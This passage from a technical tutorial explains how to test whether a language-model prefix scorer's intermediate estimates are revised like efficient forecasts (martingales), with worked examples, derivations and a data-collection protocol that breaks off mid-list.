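# Testing whether intermediate reward estimates are revised like efficient forecasts

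## What a prefix scorer forecasts and how an efficient forecaster revises

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. To judge how good a response is, developers train a second model, called a reward model, which reads the text and returns a score. Reward models usually score finished responses, but many systems also score incomplete ones so that they can abandon a line of reasoning that looks bad and use the computation on another. The score of an incomplete response is best understood as a forecast of the score the finished response will get. Economists have studied since the 1980s how a good forecaster revises a forecast as new information arrives. Their central result is that nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision.

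A *prefix* is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far. A *prefix scorer* is any model that assigns a number to a prefix. The *final judgment* is the score or correctness label given to the finished response, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An auditor records the scorer's output at *checkpoints*, such as the end of each reasoning step, and treats each output as an *estimate* of the final judgment. A *revision* is the change from one estimate to the next.

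### Models that score text

Several kinds of model can fill the role of prefix scorer, and they were built for different jobs. The standard reward model learns from pairs of finished responses to one prompt, where a rater has preferred one of the two. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big),$$

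where $r$ is the model's score at the last token and $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores enters this loss, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Nor does the loss touch the numbers that the model produces at earlier tokens.

Those earlier numbers are close to useless as forecasts. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained standard reward models on seven base models and checked how often each one picked the preferred response of a pair. Accuracy on complete responses ranged from 83.9% to 93.5%. When the models scored only the first half of each response, it fell to between 48.0% and 60.1%, where chance is 50%. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since half a response carries less evidence than a whole one, but other training methods in the same experiments were far more accurate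 on the same halves.

An *outcome reward model* comes closer. At every token, it returns a probability that the finished answer will be correct. Developers train it by copying the final label (right or wrong) onto every token of the response. A *value model*, which comes from reinforcement learning, predicts the reward still to come. When the only reward arrives at the end of the response and developers do not discount later rewards, this prediction is the expected final judgment. The two models then differ mainly in their training data. Outcome reward models learn from a fixed set of labelled responses, while value models usually learn from fresh responses by the model being trained.

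*Process reward models* do not always produce forecasts. They score reasoning at the end of each step, and their training labels typically mark the step as correct, neutral or incorrect. A step can be correct without making success likely, since a solution can open with true statements that don't help solve the problem. Some developers instead label a step by sampling completions from that point (each sampled completion is a *rollout*) and recording how they end. A model trained on these labels does learn something like a forecast. How the system combines the step scores also matters. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe two common approaches, one that scores the whole path so far and one that adds up the scores of all its steps. If every step score is positive, the sum rises at each checkpoint regardless of what the text contains, so it can't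 be read as a probability of success.

An auditor can tell what a scorer forecasts more reliably from its training target than from its name. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that the literature often uses "reward model" and "value model" interchangeably, but it uses "reward model" only for a local score of the latest step and "value model" for the long-run prospect.

### Steering with a prefix scorer

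The idea of a scorer that looks ahead from a prefix owes much to Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*. They wanted a language model to write text with some attribute, such as formality, without retraining it. Their method rests on Bayes' rule. If $x_{1:i}$ is the text up to token $i$ and $a$ is the attribute, then

$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid x_{1:i})\, P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}).$$

The language model already supplies the second factor. Yang and Klein trained a classifier to supply the first by predicting from a prefix whether the *finished* text will have the attribute. They used every prefix of each training text as a separate example, labeled by whether the full text had the attribute. One of their tasks was to complete a rhyming couplet in ten syllables. Given a first line ending in "fear", the system had written seven syllables and could have written "clear" next, but it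 wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" fell on the tenth. A classifier that predicted only whether the text rhymed *so far* would not have favored that choice. Over 154 first lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, the method met all the constraints 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the base model.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, generalised this from attributes to any reward and introduced the term "prefix scorer". Their scorer learns the expected reward of the finished response if the unmodified base model writes the rest. They use it in two ways, which can be illustrated with an invented example. Suppose a model is about to start on a mathematics problem and will take one of two methods, with probability 0.5 each. 80% of its completions reach the right answer after the first method, and 20% do after the second.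 A good prefix scorer returns 0.8 for the first method and 0.2 for the second.

Token-by-token control multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the scorer's estimate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering, and rescales the products to sum to one. With $\lambda = 2$, the multipliers are about 4.95 and 1.49, and the first method's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.77. FUDGE's rule would multiply by the estimates themselves, which gives 0.8. Blockwise control samples several continuations of fixed length from the base model, keeps the one with the highest estimate, and repeats from there. With four samples, it misses the better method only when all four use the worse one, which has probability 1/16. Blockwise control can also take little computation. In an experiment with response length as the reward, Mudgal and colleagues found that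 choosing among 6 blocks at a time did about as well as choosing among 50 complete responses, for a similar departure from the base model.

Later systems vary this method. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) applies the exponential rule to the few most likely tokens at each position, using a small scorer that adds about 3% to the computation needed to run a 65-billion-parameter language model. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) proposes using the scorer only at the tokens where the choice most affects the outcome.

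Steering does not always require the estimates to be accurate forecasts. Blockwise control uses only the ranking of the candidates, so a distortion that preserves the ranking does not change its choices. Hariri and colleagues remark that for pruning a search, the ordering of competing prefixes often matters more than overall calibration. But the exponential rule uses the size of the gaps between estimates, and a rule such as "give up below 0.1" uses their absolute level. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring unfinished prefix, may compare prefixes of different lengths, so it will favour the longest ones if a scorer's estimates rise as text accumulates.

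### Many forecasts of one event

Economists call forecasts of this kind *fixed-event* forecasts, meaning that they are made at successive dates but all predict the same quantity. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2022) gives the example of German growth in 2022, which the federal government forecast at 2.2% in April of that year and the European Commission at 1.4% in July. Uncertainty shrinks as the forecast date approaches the target. The paper estimates that, for 80% confidence, a forecaster in mid-September should attach a margin of roughly 0.35 percentage points to this year's growth and 2 points to next year's. In a *rolling-event* series, by contrast, each forecast has its own target, as when a weather service predicts tomorrow's temperature every day.

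For a language model, the final judgment replaces the year's growth, and new text replaces new economic data. The auditor has an advantage over the economist because, although the year 2022 happened only once, a language model can finish the same prefix a thousand times.

(The vocabulary has shifted and can mislead. Nordhaus (1985), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, wrote "fixed-horizon" for what economists now call fixed-event, while Krüger and Plett use "fixed-horizon" for forecasts made a constant time ahead.)

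Nordhaus's working paper introduced *efficiency* as a measure of how far a forecast incorporates the available information. Nordhaus and Durlauf had earlier shown in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* that a rational forecaster's successive revisions should fluctuate randomly. In the published version of the working paper, Nordhaus (1987) concentrated on *weak efficiency*, which takes the forecaster's own past forecasts as the information. If those forecasts help to predict the next revision, the forecaster has not fully used the information in them. For a prefix scorer, *strong efficiency* takes everything in the prefix as the information, so no feature of the text, including its length and topic, should help to predict the revision. An efficient series has no *drift*, which is the part of a revision that was predictable beforehand.

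### Why an ideal estimate has no drift

Write $Y$ for the final judgment and $H_t$ for the prefix at checkpoint $t$. Fix also a *continuation policy*, meaning the model and sampling rule that will write the rest of the response; a different policy gives a different ideal estimate. The ideal estimate is the conditional expectation

$$M_t = E[Y \mid H_t],$$

the average final judgment over all the ways in which that policy might finish the response, each weighted by its probability. Hariri and colleagues call it the continuation value, and it is the best possible score for a system that commits to one prefix and returns one completion. For a system that collects several completions and chooses among them, the worth of one more depends on those it already has.

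Training on final labels aims at exactly this quantity, even though it looks crude to attach the verdict on a whole response to its first few words. Suppose the scorer returns $f$ for the prefix $H_t$. Its expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E[(Y-f)^2 \mid H_t] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid H_t) + (M_t - f)^2.$$

The first part does not depend on $f$, and the second is zero only when $f = M_t$. Nikulkov proves this as a lemma for reward models. A real scorer has limited data and capacity, so it will miss $M_t$ by some amount, which is why it is worth testing.

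The rest follows in three steps. First, sort all the possible completions of $H_t$ by the chunk of text $c$ that comes next. The overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by how likely each group is:

$$M_t = \sum_c P(c \mid H_t)\, E[Y \mid H_t, c].$$

Adding $c$ to $H_t$ produces the next prefix, so $E[Y \mid H_t, c]$ is just the next ideal estimate, $M_{t+1}$, in the case where $c$ gets written. Hence

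$$E[M_{t+1} \mid H_t] = M_t.$$

This is the law of iterated expectations, or tower property. A sequence is a *martingale* if its expected next value, given everything known now, equals its present value. Reinforcement learning researchers call the same equation the Bellman identity. Mudgal and colleagues use it to train one version of their prefix scorer, pulling each estimate toward the average of the estimates one token later.

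Second, subtract $M_t$ from both sides. With $R_{t+1} = M_{t+1} - M_t$ for the revision,

$$E[R_{t+1} \mid H_t] = 0.$$

Third, let $Z$ be anything that an observer can compute from the prefix at checkpoint $t$. Given $H_t$, the value of $Z$ is a known number, so it comes outside the inner expectation:

$$E[Z\,R_{t+1}] = E\big[Z\,E[R_{t+1} \mid H_t]\big] = 0.$$

If $Z$ is an earlier revision, the equation implies that the earlier and later revisions are uncorrelated, since every revision has mean zero. Longer revisions are sums of short ones, so the same holds for any two stretches of the response that do not overlap. It fails for overlapping stretches because they share a revision, which correlates with itself. The *terminal error* $Y - M_t$, the final judgment minus an earlier estimate, is the sum of all the revisions still to come, and it too has mean zero given the prefix. Much of the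 economists' toolkit consists of regressions that test for violations of these equalities.

A test of revisions has to include the final judgment as the last member of the sequence. A scorer that returned 0.9 for every prefix would never revise its estimate between checkpoints, so a test of those revisions alone would find nothing wrong, even if only half the responses succeeded. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, give the exact condition for forecasts that consist of a full probability distribution. Each forecast in a sequence matches the true distribution of the outcome, given the forecasts up to that point, if and only if the sequence with the outcome added at the end is a martingale. When the final judgment is either right or wrong, a single success probability gives the full distribution, so their result applies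 directly. When a reward score can take many values, an estimate gives only the mean, and testing whether the means form a martingale does not check the rest of the distribution.

### A worked example

The two-method mathematics problem can be extended into a complete example. Before the model writes anything, the probability of success is 0.5. By the first checkpoint, the model has chosen a method, and the probability is 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely. By the second checkpoint, it has finished the main calculation. The probability has moved from 0.8 to either 1.0 or 0.6, or from 0.2 to either 0.4 or 0.0, again with equal chance. The final answer is then either right (1) or wrong (0).

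| Stage | Estimate | What can come next | Expected next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.8 or 0.2, equal chance | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 |
| First checkpoint | 0.8 | 1.0 or 0.6, equal chance | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 |
| First checkpoint | 0.2 | 0.4 or 0.0, equal chance | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.0 = 0.2 |
| Second checkpoint | 1.0 | right, for certain | 1.0 |
| Second checkpoint | 0.6 | right with probability 0.6, otherwise wrong | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
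| Second checkpoint | 0.4 | right with probability 0.4, otherwise wrong | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 |
| Second checkpoint | 0.0 | wrong, for certain | 0.0 |

In every row, the expected next value equals the current estimate, so the sequence is a martingale. The four estimates at the second checkpoint are equally likely and average 0.5, the success rate the model started with.

The first revision is +0.3 or −0.3 and the second is +0.2 or −0.2, with all four combinations equally likely. Their products are +0.06, −0.06, −0.06 and +0.06, which average to zero, so the two revisions are uncorrelated. Revisions over overlapping stretches can be positively correlated even when the scorer is faultless. For example, the revision from the start to the second checkpoint and the revision from the first checkpoint to the final judgment both include the second revision, so their covariance is that revision's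 variance, 0.04.

An efficient forecaster's last revision can be uncorrelated with its current estimate and still depend on it. From an estimate of 1.0 or 0.0, the last revision is certain to be zero, while from 0.6 it is either +0.4 or −0.6. The estimate therefore indicates how large the last revision is likely to be. The average revision from 0.6 is still zero, because a 60% chance of +0.4 cancels a 40% chance of −0.6.

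The martingale property also allows long runs in one direction. A quarter of all responses go 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and end in a right answer, and another quarter go 0.5, 0.2, 0.0 and end in a wrong one. Scores therefore move in only one direction on half of all responses, and the scorer has made no mistake on any of them. The property concerns the average over all possible continuations of a prefix, and a single response shows only one of them. The shape of one plotted trajectory, whether a steady climb or a jagged line, is therefore not evidence of either drift or efficiency.

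Averaging over many responses does not help if the auditor picks them by how they ended. Among responses that end in a right answer, 80% had an estimate of 0.8 at the first checkpoint and 20% had 0.2, so their average was 0.68. That average rises to 0.76 at the second checkpoint and then to 1. For responses that end in a wrong answer, the average falls from 0.32 to 0.24 and then to 0. A chart of only the correct responses therefore slopes upward even for a perfectly efficient scorer, because they were selected using information that was not available when the estimates were made. Steering also selects among continuations, but it does so during generation, using the scorer's own estimates.

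An efficient scorer can be less accurate than an inefficient one. In the example, a scorer that returns 0.5 until the answer appears is weakly efficient, because its past estimates never vary and so cannot predict anything, and the final judgment does average 0.5. Its mean squared terminal error is 0.25 at every checkpoint. A scorer that returns 0.7 where the truth is 0.8 and 0.3 where the truth is 0.2 is inefficient, because each rise is followed by a further rise of 0.1 on average, and each fall by a further fall of 0.1. Yet it is much more useful than the constant scorer, since its mean squared error at the first checkpoint is 0.17, close to the ideal scorer's 0.16. Wilkinson and Ferro acknowledge this in their definition, which lets a forecaster ignore available information as long as each forecast uses at least what the earlier ones used. The constant scorer fails the test of strong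 efficiency, because anyone who reads which method the model has chosen can predict that its terminal error will average +0.3 or −0.3.

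## Choosing the quantity that should show no drift

The derivation of the no-drift property assumed a fixed policy for writing the rest of the response and a fixed final judgment for the scorer to forecast. It also assumed that each estimate is a mean, and that the mean is of the judgment itself rather than, say, its logarithm. If any of these four assumptions fails in practice, a perfect scorer can drift and a poor one can pass. An auditor should settle all four before looking at any results, since otherwise it is too easy to keep adjusting them until the scorer passes.

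### The continuation policy

A prefix has no success probability of its own. A strong model may recover from a wrong turn that would sink a weaker one, so the same text can deserve a 0.8 with one model and a 0.5 with another. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error this creates. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that wrote the completions behind the training labels, $\pi_2$ the policy now in use, and $q^{\pi}$ the true success probability when $\pi$ finishes the response. For an estimate $f$,

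$$f - q^{\pi_2} = (f - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2}).$$

The first term is the scorer's own error. The second would remain even if the scorer were perfect, and it is positive whenever a strong model produced the labels and a weaker one writes the response. Qiao and colleagues found this pattern in a scorer for problems with images. On held-out data from a familiar dataset, labelled the same way as the training data, its errors centred on zero. When a 2-billion-parameter model wrote 16 continuations of each prefix, the scorer overestimated their success on average, more so on unfamiliar problems. Such estimates must fall on average before the response ends.

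A scorer should be tested on responses from the policy that its training target assumes, and again on responses from the deployed policy if the two differ. A scorer that passes the first test and fails the second is forecasting reward for the policy assumed in training rather than the deployed one.

"Policy" here covers the sampling temperature, the tools and the length limit as well as the model's weights. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that success probability is a martingale under a fixed policy to train robots, and includes the remaining budget in the history. In one example, a robot loses its grip on a hammer and runs out of actions while still trying to recover it. Whether it could still succeed after losing its grip depended partly on how many actions it had left. Likewise, a half-finished proof is less likely to succeed with 50 tokens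 left than with 5,000. If the scorer isn't given the limit, the number of tokens remaining may predict its revisions.

Steering changes the policy too. Mudgal and colleagues define their scorer's target under the unmodified base model, so the expected revision is zero on the base model's own text, but steering is meant to make it positive. In the two-method problem, token-by-token control with $\lambda = 2$ raised the chance of the better method to 0.77. The expected estimate at the first checkpoint is then 0.66, up from 0.5 at the start. That rise of 0.16 is the benefit of steering, and an auditor would be wrong to count it as a defect in the scorer.

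### The final judgment

The last member of the sequence can be the scorer's own output on the finished response or an independent label, such as an answer check. Write $S_t$ for the scorer's output at checkpoint $t$ and $S_T$ for its output at the end. Then

$$Y - S_t = (S_T - S_t) + (Y - S_T).$$

A test against $S_T$ measures only the first bracket, which is how far the score will still move, and misses the second, which is the scorer's error on the finished text. A scorer that overrates long responses could therefore pass by perfectly predicting its own inflated final score.

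Nikulkov tests against the scorer's own final score because preference data never include the true reward. This assumes that the final score is an unbiased estimate of the true reward. He also notes that the score often jumps at the end-of-response token, because until then the model could still have added or corrected something. The auditor should therefore read $S_T$ after that token.

For some scorers a test against their own output can't fail. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define the reward of a response as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that a trained and a reference language model give it, and $\beta$ is a constant. They score a prefix with the same formula applied to the text so far. When the reference model writes the next token $y$, the ratio changes by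 an expected factor of

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 1.$$

So the ratio is a martingale for any two language models that allow the same tokens, even if neither was trained on a reward. The estimates can fail a drift test only if the test uses an independent label.

An auditor who wants to know whether the scores track quality therefore needs the independent label. The scorer's own last output is the right target when the same scorer will also choose among the finished responses and the auditor wants to know how it will rank them. When both targets are available, the results for both are worth reporting.

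The judgment must also concern the finished response. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels a prefix by whether it already contains a logical error, and points out that this label can change in only one direction, since nothing written later removes the error. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of introducing the first error. A perfect score for "no error so far" starts at 1 and averages 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two, so it drifts down even though it is always correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the score of a step as the probability, given the prefix, that the final answer will be correct, and that quantity should not drift.

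### The statistic

Economists met this problem in surveys. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks people what they believe they will earn in four months, a sensible person might give the mean of the possibilities, the median, or the single most likely figure (the mode). *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) provides tests for each interpretation. If $f$ is a mean forecast of $Y$, then $f - Y$ should average zero, whatever the forecaster knew. For a median forecast, the quantity that should average zero is +1 when $Y$ falls below $f$ and −1 when $Y$ falls above it. The mode of a continuous quantity has no exact equivalent in general, so the paper approximates one by concentrating on outcomes close to the forecast, in a window that shrinks as the sample grows.

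Whether the forecasts passed a test of rationality depended on whether they were read as means, medians or modes. In nearly 4,000 answers about income, Dimitriadis and colleagues rejected rationality for the mean and the median but not for the mode, so people seem to have reported the most likely outcome. For the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of US growth, they rejected it for the median and the mode but not for the mean.

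Only the mean has the no-drift property, because the law of iterated expectations applies to averages. When the final judgment is 0 or 1, the mode is the more likely label. At a prefix with success probability 0.8, a perfect mode forecast is 1, and the final judgment minus the forecast averages −0.2. At 0.2, the forecast is 0 and the difference averages +0.2. A test designed for means would wrongly indicate over-reaction in a forecaster that had correctly reported the mode, as asked. This can also happen when a language model is prompted to predict a score from 1 to 10, since taking its most probable score gives a mode. Averaging the scores weighted by their probabilities gives the mean, which the auditor should extract where possible. If only a median or mode is available, a test suited to that statistic can compare each estimate with the final judgment, but there is no reason to expect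 the revisions to average zero.

Some process reward models forecast the maximum outcome over several rollouts. Yuan and colleagues describe "hard" labels, which mark a step as good if any of several rollouts from it succeeds. With eight rollouts and a success probability of 0.2, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.8^8 = 0.83$, and a scorer trained on such labels will learn to return 0.83. In the two-method problem, a perfect scorer of this kind would start at 0.996 and average 0.916 at the first checkpoint. "Soft" labels record the fraction of rollouts that succeed, so a scorer trained on them estimates the mean.

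Asymmetric losses also move the target. A forecaster who suffers more from errors in one direction will shade the forecast to avoid them. A standard example is the linex loss, $e^{a(Y-f)} - a(Y-f) - 1$, which for positive $a$ punishes forecasts that are too low more heavily. Setting the derivative of its expected value to zero gives the best forecast,

$$f = \frac{1}{a}\log E[e^{aY} \mid H_t].$$

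If $Y$ is normally distributed, this equals the mean plus $a/2$ times the variance. The variance falls as the response approaches its end, so the forecast drifts down towards the mean when $a$ is positive and up towards it when $a$ is negative.

Developers sometimes build in such a bias on purpose. Qiao and colleagues average several scorers and then shift weight towards the lower ones, multiplying the weight of each by $e^{-f/\beta}$, where $f$ is its estimate and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shift. If two equally weighted scorers return 0.9 and 0.7, their average is 0.8, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the shift lowers the combined estimate to 0.72. This discount disappears when the scorers agree, so if they agree more as text accumulates, the combined estimate will rise predictably. To test what the scorers have learned, the auditor should use the average before the shift. The shifted estimate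 should be tested separately, on text by the weaker policy that the discount is meant to correct for, to check whether the discount is too large or too small.

### The scale

Suppose an estimate of 0.8 will move to 0.95 or 0.65 with equal chance. The average is 0.8, so the probability has no drift. In log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the same estimate moves from 1.386 to either 2.944 or 0.619. These average 1.782, so the log-odds drift up by about 0.40. By symmetry, the log-odds of an estimate of 0.2 that moves to 0.35 or 0.05 drift down by the same amount. High estimates therefore tend to rise in log-odds and low ones tend to fall, which is the same pattern that under-reaction produces. An auditor who works in log-odds can therefore wrongly conclude that a perfect scorer under-reacts.

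Bayes' rule explains the drift. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, show that for a right-or-wrong judgment, a fixed policy and no discounting, the true success probability $M_t$ obeys

$$\operatorname{logit} M_{t+1} - \operatorname{logit} M_t = \log \frac{P(c \mid H_t, Y=1)}{P(c \mid H_t, Y=0)},$$

where $c$ is the text just written and $\operatorname{logit}$ means log-odds. Each increment is a log-likelihood ratio: it measures how much more common that text is among responses that will succeed than among those that will fail. In the example, the favourable text has probability 0.594 among successes and 0.125 among failures, and $\log(0.594/0.125)$ is 1.558, the distance from 1.386 to 2.944. The increments average +0.613 among responses that will succeed and −0.477 among those that will fail. Since 80% succeed, the overall average is $0.8 \times 0.613 - 0.2 \times 0.477 = 0.395$.

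Wang and colleagues use the identity to build a value model, but they warn that the increments a model learns may not equal the true ratios. They apply $\sigma$ to the accumulated log-odds to get a probability, which is the number to audit.

Not every log-ratio is a change in log-odds. In *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same identity and then examine scores that compare a token's probability given a helpful hint with its probability given a misleading one. These scores use the same formula, but with hints in place of eventual success and failure. On competition mathematics, a correct response outscored an incorrect one about 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. On biology questions, where the hint was the correct answer, a related score ranked the correct response higher between 81% and 92% of the time.

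The auditor should generally test on the scale on which the scorer learned to predict a mean, or on a linear function of that scale. Any nonlinear transformation can create or hide drift. Mudgal and colleagues used the log-probability from a classifier as one of their rewards, so the matching prefix scorer forecasts a mean log-probability. If a response is equally likely to end with a classifier probability of 0.9 or 0.1, that mean is −1.20. Exponentiating it gives 0.30, although the mean probability is 0.5.

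A further problem is that reward models trained on preference pairs give each prompt its own arbitrary zero. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by an amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$, because both imply the same preferences between responses. This amount cancels from revisions within a response, so tests against the scorer's own final score are unaffected. But scores cannot be compared across prompts, or directly with a 0-or-1 label. One remedy is to subtract the score of a fixed reference response to the same prompt.

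The difference between two such scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. A mean reward and a mean probability of beating the reference are therefore different forecasts, and an estimate generally cannot be free of drift on both scales.

### Soft values

A common aim in alignment is to raise the reward $r$ without moving far from the base model. The usual measure of distance between two policies is the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = \sum p \log(p/q)$, which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The policy that maximises the expected reward minus $1/b$ times its divergence from the base model multiplies the base probability of each complete response by $e^{br}$ and rescales. Call it the *tilted* policy. To sample from it one token at a time, a system needs the *soft value* of each prefix,

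$$V_t = \frac{1}{b}\log E_{\text{base}}[e^{br} \mid H_t].$$

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how soft values at every prefix turn the target for whole responses into next-token probabilities. A soft value is also the best forecast under linex loss with $a = b$, so it is optimistic and drifts even when it is exact.

By definition, $e^{bV_t}$ is the conditional expectation of the fixed quantity $e^{br}$. It is therefore a martingale under the base policy:

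$$E_{\text{base}}[e^{bV_{t+1}} \mid H_t] = e^{bV_t}.$$

Now let $\pi(c)$ be the base model's probability of writing $c$ next. The completions that begin with $c$ have total weight $\pi(c)\,e^{bV_{t+1}}$ after tilting, out of a total of $e^{bV_t}$. So the tilted policy writes $c$ with probability

$$\pi^*(c) = \pi(c)\, e^{b(V_{t+1} - V_t)}.$$

Averaging $e^{-bV_{t+1}}$ with these probabilities gives

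$$\sum_c \pi(c)\, e^{b(V_{t+1}-V_t)}\, e^{-bV_{t+1}} = e^{-bV_t},$$

so $e^{-bV}$ is a martingale under the tilted policy. Finally, taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ shows that every revision of the soft value is a log-ratio of the two policies, $V_{t+1} - V_t = \frac{1}{b}\log\frac{\pi^*(c)}{\pi(c)}$. Its average depends on who is writing:

$$E_{\text{base}}[V_{t+1} - V_t \mid H_t] = -\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)}{b}, \qquad E_{\text{tilted}}[V_{t+1} - V_t \mid H_t] = +\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi)}{b}.$$

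*PITA* (2025) states the second result in another form: the soft value equals the expected next soft value under the optimal policy, minus the KL penalty for that step.

In the two-method problem, the drifts have the expected signs. With $b = 1$ and a reward of 1 for a right answer, the soft value at success probability $p$ is $\log(1 - p + pe)$. This is 0.620 at the start, 0.865 after the first method and 0.295 after the second. The base model picks each method half the time, so its average is 0.580, a fall of 0.040. The tilted policy picks the first method with probability 0.639, so its average is 0.659, a rise of 0.039. The sizes of these changes equal the two divergences. An auditor who pooled base and steered responses could see the opposite drifts cancel and wrongly conclude that the soft value is an ordinary mean.

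Yuan and colleagues prove that their prefix score is a soft value under the reference model, with $\beta = 1/b$. This is an exponential average of the reward, although they call it an exact expectation, and their next proposition shows that it lies between the mean and the maximum. Their experiments used $\beta = 0.05$, or $b = 20$, which gives a 0-or-1 judgment with success probability 0.2 a soft value of 0.92.

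*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that existing implementations then apply $\sigma$ to this prefix score and treat the result as the probability that a step is correct. Before the first token, the ratio of the two models' probabilities is 1, so the score is 0 and the supposed probability is 0.5 for every prompt, whatever its difficulty. On text generated by the reference model, this supposed probability then tends to fall, because the ratio has no drift and the supposed probability is a concave function of it when $\beta$ is below 1.

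### Discounts, penalties and several candidates

Value models from reinforcement learning may discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per token. An exact discounted value then rises by a factor of $1/\gamma$ per token on average, because the reward is getting closer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a prefix that has a 0.8 chance of success and exactly 100 tokens to go is worth 0.29. The auditor can remove this drift by multiplying the value at token $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and the final judgment by $\gamma^T$ for a response of $T$ tokens.

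When each token carries a penalty, the value counts only the penalties still to come, so it rises on average as the response incurs them. The quantity that should show no drift is the current value plus the reward and penalties received so far. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) studies value functions of this kind, in which each token is penalized for departing from the starting model. The soft value drifts upward under the tilted policy for the same reason. Nikulkov avoided the complication by leaving the KL penalty out of the reward and setting $\gamma$ to 1, so that one model could serve as both reward and value model.

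A search that keeps several candidates needs a different target, the expected improvement over the best response found so far. Suppose a system will return its best response and already has one worth 0.7. One unfinished prefix is certain to end at 0.6, and another will end at 1 or 0 with equal chance. Finishing the first gains nothing, even though it has the higher mean, while finishing the second gains 0.15 on average. The expected improvement has no drift as long as the best response stays the same. If another candidate finishes at 0.9, the expected improvement from the second prefix drops to 0.05, although its text has not changed. The auditor can still test a scorer's mean estimates on single completions, but passing that test does not make them the right priorities for the search.

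### Writing the hypothesis down

Let $X_t$ be the series that the auditor computes from the scorer's output and tests for drift. The right choice of $X_t$ depends on what the scorer learned to predict.

| Scorer's output | Series $X_t$ | Last member $X_T$ | Who writes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability $p_t$ | $p_t$ | 1 or 0 | The policy assumed in training |
| Log-odds $\ell_t$ of success | $\sigma(\ell_t)$ | 1 or 0 | The policy assumed in training |
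| Mean pairwise reward $S_t$ | $S_t$ | Own score $S_T$ | The policy assumed in training |
| Soft value $V_t$ | $e^{bV_t}$ | $e^{br}$ | The base policy |
| Soft value $V_t$ | $e^{-bV_t}$ | $e^{-br}$ | The tilted policy |
| Discounted value $V_t$ | $\gamma^t V_t$ | $\gamma^T Y$ | The policy assumed in training |
| Value $V_t$ net of penalties | Received so far $+\,V_t$ | Total received | The policy assumed in training |

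The auditor can then complete the following statement, with one entry for each blank:

> On prompts from ____, with responses written by ____ (model, sampling settings, tools, length limit), the final judgment is ____. The scorer's output is a forecast of the final judgment's ____ (mean, or another statistic) on the scale ____. The tested series is $X_t =$ ____, ending in $X_T =$ ____. At every checkpoint, $E[X_{t+1} - X_t \mid H_t] = 0$.

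For a model that scores mathematics solutions, a completed version might read:

The unsteered base model answers 2,000 held-out competition problems at temperature 1, without tools and with at most 8,000 tokens per response. The final judgment is 1 if an answer checker accepts the result and 0 otherwise. The scorer's output, $\ell_t$, is a forecast of the log-odds that the checker will accept. The tested series is the corresponding probability, $X_t = \sigma(\ell_t)$, and ends in the checker's label. If the forecasts are efficient, $E[X_{t+1} - X_t \mid H_t] = 0$ at every checkpoint.

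## Collecting scored responses without looking ahead

The hypothesis concerns the average revision after each prefix, over everything the policy might write next. To test it, the auditor must sample those continuations without regard to how they turned out. Small choices in preparing the data can break this condition and make a perfect scorer appear to drift.

### The sampling protocol

1. Draw prompts at random from the population named in the hypothesis, leaving out any that the scorer saw in training.
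2. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the stated continuation policy. Keep them all, including those that hit the length limit or never reach an answer. These have a final judgment too, usually 0.
3. Place checkpoints by a rule that uses only text already written, such as every 200 tokens or every blank line.
4. At each checkpoint, record the estimate, the number of tokens so far, and anything else in the prefix that might help to predict later revisions.
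5. Record the final judgment as the last member of the series.
6. Keep a finished response in the table at all later checkpoints, with its final judgment as its value.

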